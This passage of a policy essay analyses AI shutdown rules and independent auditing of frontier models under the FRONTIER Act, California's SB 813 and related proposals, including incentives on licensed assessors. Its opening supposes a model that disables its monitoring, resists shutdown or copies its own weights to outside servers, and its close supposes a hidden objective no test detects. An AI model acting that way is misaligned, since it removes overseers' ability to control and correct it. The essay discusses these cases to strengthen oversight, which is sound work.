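An immediate full stop is still the better rule if a smaller measure would leave an unacceptable chance of irreversible harm. The clearest case is a model that has been shown to help materially with a mass-casualty weapon and has no tested safeguard to block that help. Halving the number of users or slowing the answers would achieve too little, because one successful user may be enough to cause the harm.

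The same applies to a model that has disabled its monitoring or resisted a shutdown command in real use. Restrictions depend on monitoring and shutdown controls, and the developer can no longer assume that those work. If a model is copying its own weights to outside servers, or an intruder is stealing them, the developer should cut the connections and stop the affected servers before investigating. Delay could allow many copies to run where officials can't stop them.

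A developer should also not publish the weights of an unverified model with a potentially catastrophic capability, because nobody can throttle or recall a downloaded copy. The developer could still offer the model through its own servers under a conditional permit.

Even in these cases, a hospital or power grid may need a few minutes to switch to a backup. The developer can stop every other use first and keep a closely supervised connection open for the handover. Once the immediate danger is over, the model could return in stages, starting with a few vetted users, without the tools involved in the incident, and under a permit that expires unless the repair holds up in testing.

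## What would independent audit change?

Under conditional deployment, someone has to judge whether the conditions are working. So far the developer has mostly done this. OpenAI decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough, as Anthropic did for Opus 4. With an independent audit, an outsider would make some or all of that judgement.

### Keeping to the plan and being safe enough

People use the word "audit" for two jobs. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan. In a risk assessment, the assessor judges whether the remaining danger is acceptable, regardless of the plan.

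Suppose a developer plans to try 3,000 jailbreak prompts before each release and to hold the model back if more than ten succeed. Eight succeed, and the developer releases the model. A compliance auditor reads the logs, reruns a sample and correctly reports that the developer followed its plan. The auditor hasn't considered whether the prompts resembled what attackers would try or why the limit was ten, both of which a risk assessor would have to consider.

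A shutdown rule depends on whether the model is safe enough, which only a risk assessment can determine. If the rule accepted compliance audits as verification, a developer could pass by promising very little, while a developer that promised a lot and skipped a step might have to shut down a safe model. Compliance audits are still useful because they make it harder for developers to quietly drop a promise. They also rely mostly on records, so an auditor can usually finish on time with a clear answer.

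### Licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act text that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 bases its audit and verification requirements on the developer's size. A frontier developer needs a yearly compliance audit if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. If it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion, it must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). Because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, a company that spent $20 billion but had almost no revenue would need neither an audit nor an IVO, however capable its model is.

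The IVO assesses the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and repairs, including for models that only the developer's staff use. It judges whether these achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

That definition is sensible but very hard to apply. If a model brings benefits of $10 billion a year and the feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the risk is acceptable as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1% a year. If the developer persuades the IVO that the benefits are $50 billion, the limit rises to 5%. The IVO would then need to know whether the true chance is 0.5% or 6%, and no current test can distinguish between the two.

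To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods to the Commerce Department. The department must find those methods adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach the acceptable level. Applied strictly, this requirement would disqualify every applicant today, so officials would probably have to accept something weaker.

An IVO must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the developer and the department at the same time, so the developer can't withhold a bad one. The report describes the methods, any limits on access, the weaknesses found and the recommended repairs. If the IVO later decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. But it doesn't approve each model, and a developer can release a new one between reports.

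### If the developer leaves a fault unrepaired

Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a developer's monitoring misses agents that run for longer than an hour, and recommends extending it. The July text then sets these deadlines:

- By 15 March, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do.
- Within seven days of that answer, the IVO gives its opinion on whether this is adequate.
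- By 31 March, the developer sends the opinion to the department and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

If the developer answered that it would change nothing, the department has a written opinion that the risk is unacceptable but few ways to act on it. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for not hiring an IVO, withholding access or failing to report, but the listed penalties don't cover leaving a weakness in place. The department can order another assessment. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case within 72 hours for a possible emergency order, but a model whose risk is unacceptable and not imminent keeps running.

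The department might be able to close this gap by regulation, since the bill requires it to write provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action". But that phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing IVOs, so it may refer only to an IVO's own failings. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but asked for more tools to make companies fix gaps early. A penalty for failing to fix a reported weakness would be one such tool.

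### California's law and Anthropic's draft

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom has since ordered agencies to speed up implementation of this law and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

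One earlier version of SB 813 made certification a defence against liability if an AI system injured someone, and another created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Such legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to get certified and an equally strong reason to look for the easiest certifier. Both reasons are much weaker under the final law, which treats an audit only as relevant evidence.

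In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a version of the bill that also included a commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and "advanced" standards for systems that go well beyond it. The legislature dropped the commission and the standards, so each independent verification organisation (IVO) will propose its own methods.

California's November 2026 recommendations would make independent assessment mandatory. Licensed IVOs would turn state standards into tests, assess developers continually and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke licences and should consider assigning IVOs to developers itself.

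These recommendations need legislation, and Congress could block them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on third-party audits, though Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's revision would let stronger state laws survive.

Anthropic's October draft bill would keep auditors employed continuously. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, in the readings Mowshowitz collected, considers this provision and the draft's rules on access to information better than the FRONTIER Act's. But the draft does not provide for government licensing of auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

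| | FRONTIER Act, July text | SB 813 | California's November proposals | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an assessor? | Yes, the largest ones | No | Yes, large ones | Yes |
| Who approves the assessor? | Commerce Department | State agency | State | No government licence |
| Who chooses the assessor? | Developer | Developer | Developer, or possibly the state | Developer |
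| Status | Bill under revision | Law; criteria due by 2028 | Recommendations | Leaked draft |

### What the assessor stands to lose

An assessor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to pass that developer's models. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. SB 813 forbids designated independent verification organizations to accept fees that depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act applies the same ban to compliance auditors. But under either ban, a developer could still switch to a different assessor the next year.

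Under the FRONTIER Act, the department must revoke an IVO's licence if it finds that models the IVO verified fall short of acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair, and that the developer's failure to make the repair caused the shortfall. An IVO worried about its licence therefore has a reason to report every weakness it can think of.

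Which pressure is stronger depends on how often mistakes are discovered. Suppose an IVO has four equal clients. If it reports a serious weakness, there is a 30% chance that the client replaces it, an expected loss of 0.3 clients. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that the department finds out and revokes its licence, which would lose it all four clients, an expected loss of 0.2. The IVO therefore expects to lose less by keeping quiet. If the department ordered enough repeat assessments to raise the 5% to 10%, the expected loss from keeping quiet would rise to 0.4, and the IVO would expect to lose less by reporting. Assigning IVOs to developers would reduce the expected loss from reporting, because a client that can't choose its assessor can't easily replace it.

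Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs. The July text makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may be necessary to get anyone to enter the business, but it leaves loss of the licence as the main threat.

To see how these pressures would affect a shutdown default, take the earlier example of 100 models, 5 of them dangerous. Assume that auditors report a third of unverified results as passes to please clients, and a third of passes as deficiencies to protect their licences, whether or not the model is dangerous. The last column gives the total loss, counting each stop as 1 and the harm from a dangerous model as 50.

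| Pressure on the assessor | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models running | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 0.25 | 74 |
| To pass | 38 | 1.83 | 133 |
| To report deficiencies | 70 | 0.17 | 83 |
| Both | 51 | 1.75 | 141 |

Having both pressures is worse than having either alone, because each replaces some verdicts based on evidence with verdicts based on the assessor's interests. Leniency can still reduce the total loss when the default is too strict. If a dangerous model did only 10 times as much harm as a stop, for example, the pressure to pass would cut the loss from 64 to 60.

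Under the FRONTIER Act itself, excessive reporting would cause few false stops, because a reported deficiency doesn't stop a model. It would mainly produce long reports that make serious faults hard for officials to find. A regulator could discourage both excessive reporting and missed faults by giving IVOs some sound models and some with known weaknesses, then publishing how often each IVO misjudged them.

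An IVO must describe any limits on its ability to assess a developer, but the bill doesn't specify whether reporting inconclusive evidence counts as reporting a fault. A cautious IVO would call the missing evidence a deficiency and recommend restrictions until the developer supplied it.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer continuously, rather than arriving every six months. This should reduce missed checks, because the evaluator can start testing while a model is still in training. Continuous presence also makes it harder for the developer to hide an unfavourable test. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would use government employees as embedded evaluators, whereas the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on IVOs.

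An evaluator with inside access will see material that a developer has good reason to keep private. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the public version of an IVO's report omit trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify any omissions. The department can demand the full report. If a federal or participating state official considers a redaction too broad, the department must review it within 30 days of a request.

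Anthropic's June framework would let an evaluator say more in public. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, then publish a review. The review would cover whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with the company's risk estimate.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. They agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The quoted wording could describe either kind of audit. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits to be mandatory for all frontier developers. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, told AP that oversight gets harder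 as models become more powerful.

Placing an evaluator inside an AI company isn't enough if nobody acts on what the evaluator finds. Bank supervisors had identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank years before it failed. An embedded evaluator may also come to see problems the way the company does, so a law could rotate evaluators between companies.

### Private assessors or the government?

Supporters of private assessors expect competition to improve testing methods. Fathom argues that AI changes too fast for any method written into law to keep up. It says competing independent verification organisations can refine their methods, while the government revokes the licences of those whose work proves unreliable.

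Khan doubts that a market of private assessors is worth building at the current scale. The assessors would have to start from scratch, and with only about five frontier laboratories, a government team might be faster and more independent. If each laboratory needed a standing team of 20, one agency could cover all five with 100 people. A competitive market would need more people, because developers can switch assessors only if some assessors have spare staff.

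A small market also weakens the threat to revoke a licence. If there were only two IVOs and the department revoked one's licence, half the developers might have no assessor. Officials would hesitate to do that, and the IVOs would know it. The FRONTIER Act requires Congress's audit office to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, which would at least expose the problem.

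Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers government reviews because outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

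The FRONTIER Act also protects developers from a shortage of IVOs. Their duty to retain one begins no earlier than a year after the department licenses an IVO with capacity to take on work, so if none qualifies, the duty never begins. Under a shutdown default, the same shortage would cause models to be shut down.

Government evaluators don't need to please a client, but they answer to politicians, who may want a model passed or a company punished. They also have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the laboratories and the IVOs. In one workable compromise, private IVOs would do the routine assessments, the government would assign them and pay them from a levy on developers, and a small public team would repeat a sample of those assessments and handle classified tests.

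### Questions that access cannot settle

Audits work well when the question is narrow and the auditor has enough access to answer it. The Assembly committee gives the example of a booking program that American Airlines supplied to other carriers in the 1980s. An audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of the results even when they were longer or more expensive.

Better auditing would also prevent some false stops. Suppose that, of the 57 safe models stopped in the example, 20 were stopped because their checks weren't finished on time and 37 because their results were inconclusive. Of the 75 safe models whose checks were finished on time, 38 passed, or about half. If embedded evaluators finished the 20 late checks on time and the same share passed, about 10 more models could run, and false stops would fall from 57 to about 47. The remaining models would need better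 tests or a narrower claim to verify.

An assessor can help to narrow a general finding, such as "the safeguards are inadequate", into a recommendation the developer can act on, such as "monitor agents that run for more than an hour, then repeat these 200 attacks". Most stop rules lack a restart condition, and an official could use a recommendation like this as one.

Independent audit would not help with a question that no known method can answer. If five independent assessors have full access to a model and use the same tests to look for a hidden objective, they may all find nothing because the tests cannot detect one. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence against carelessness or bribery than against a hidden objective. An honest assessor would report that the question was still open, and the law would still have to specify whether the model may run.
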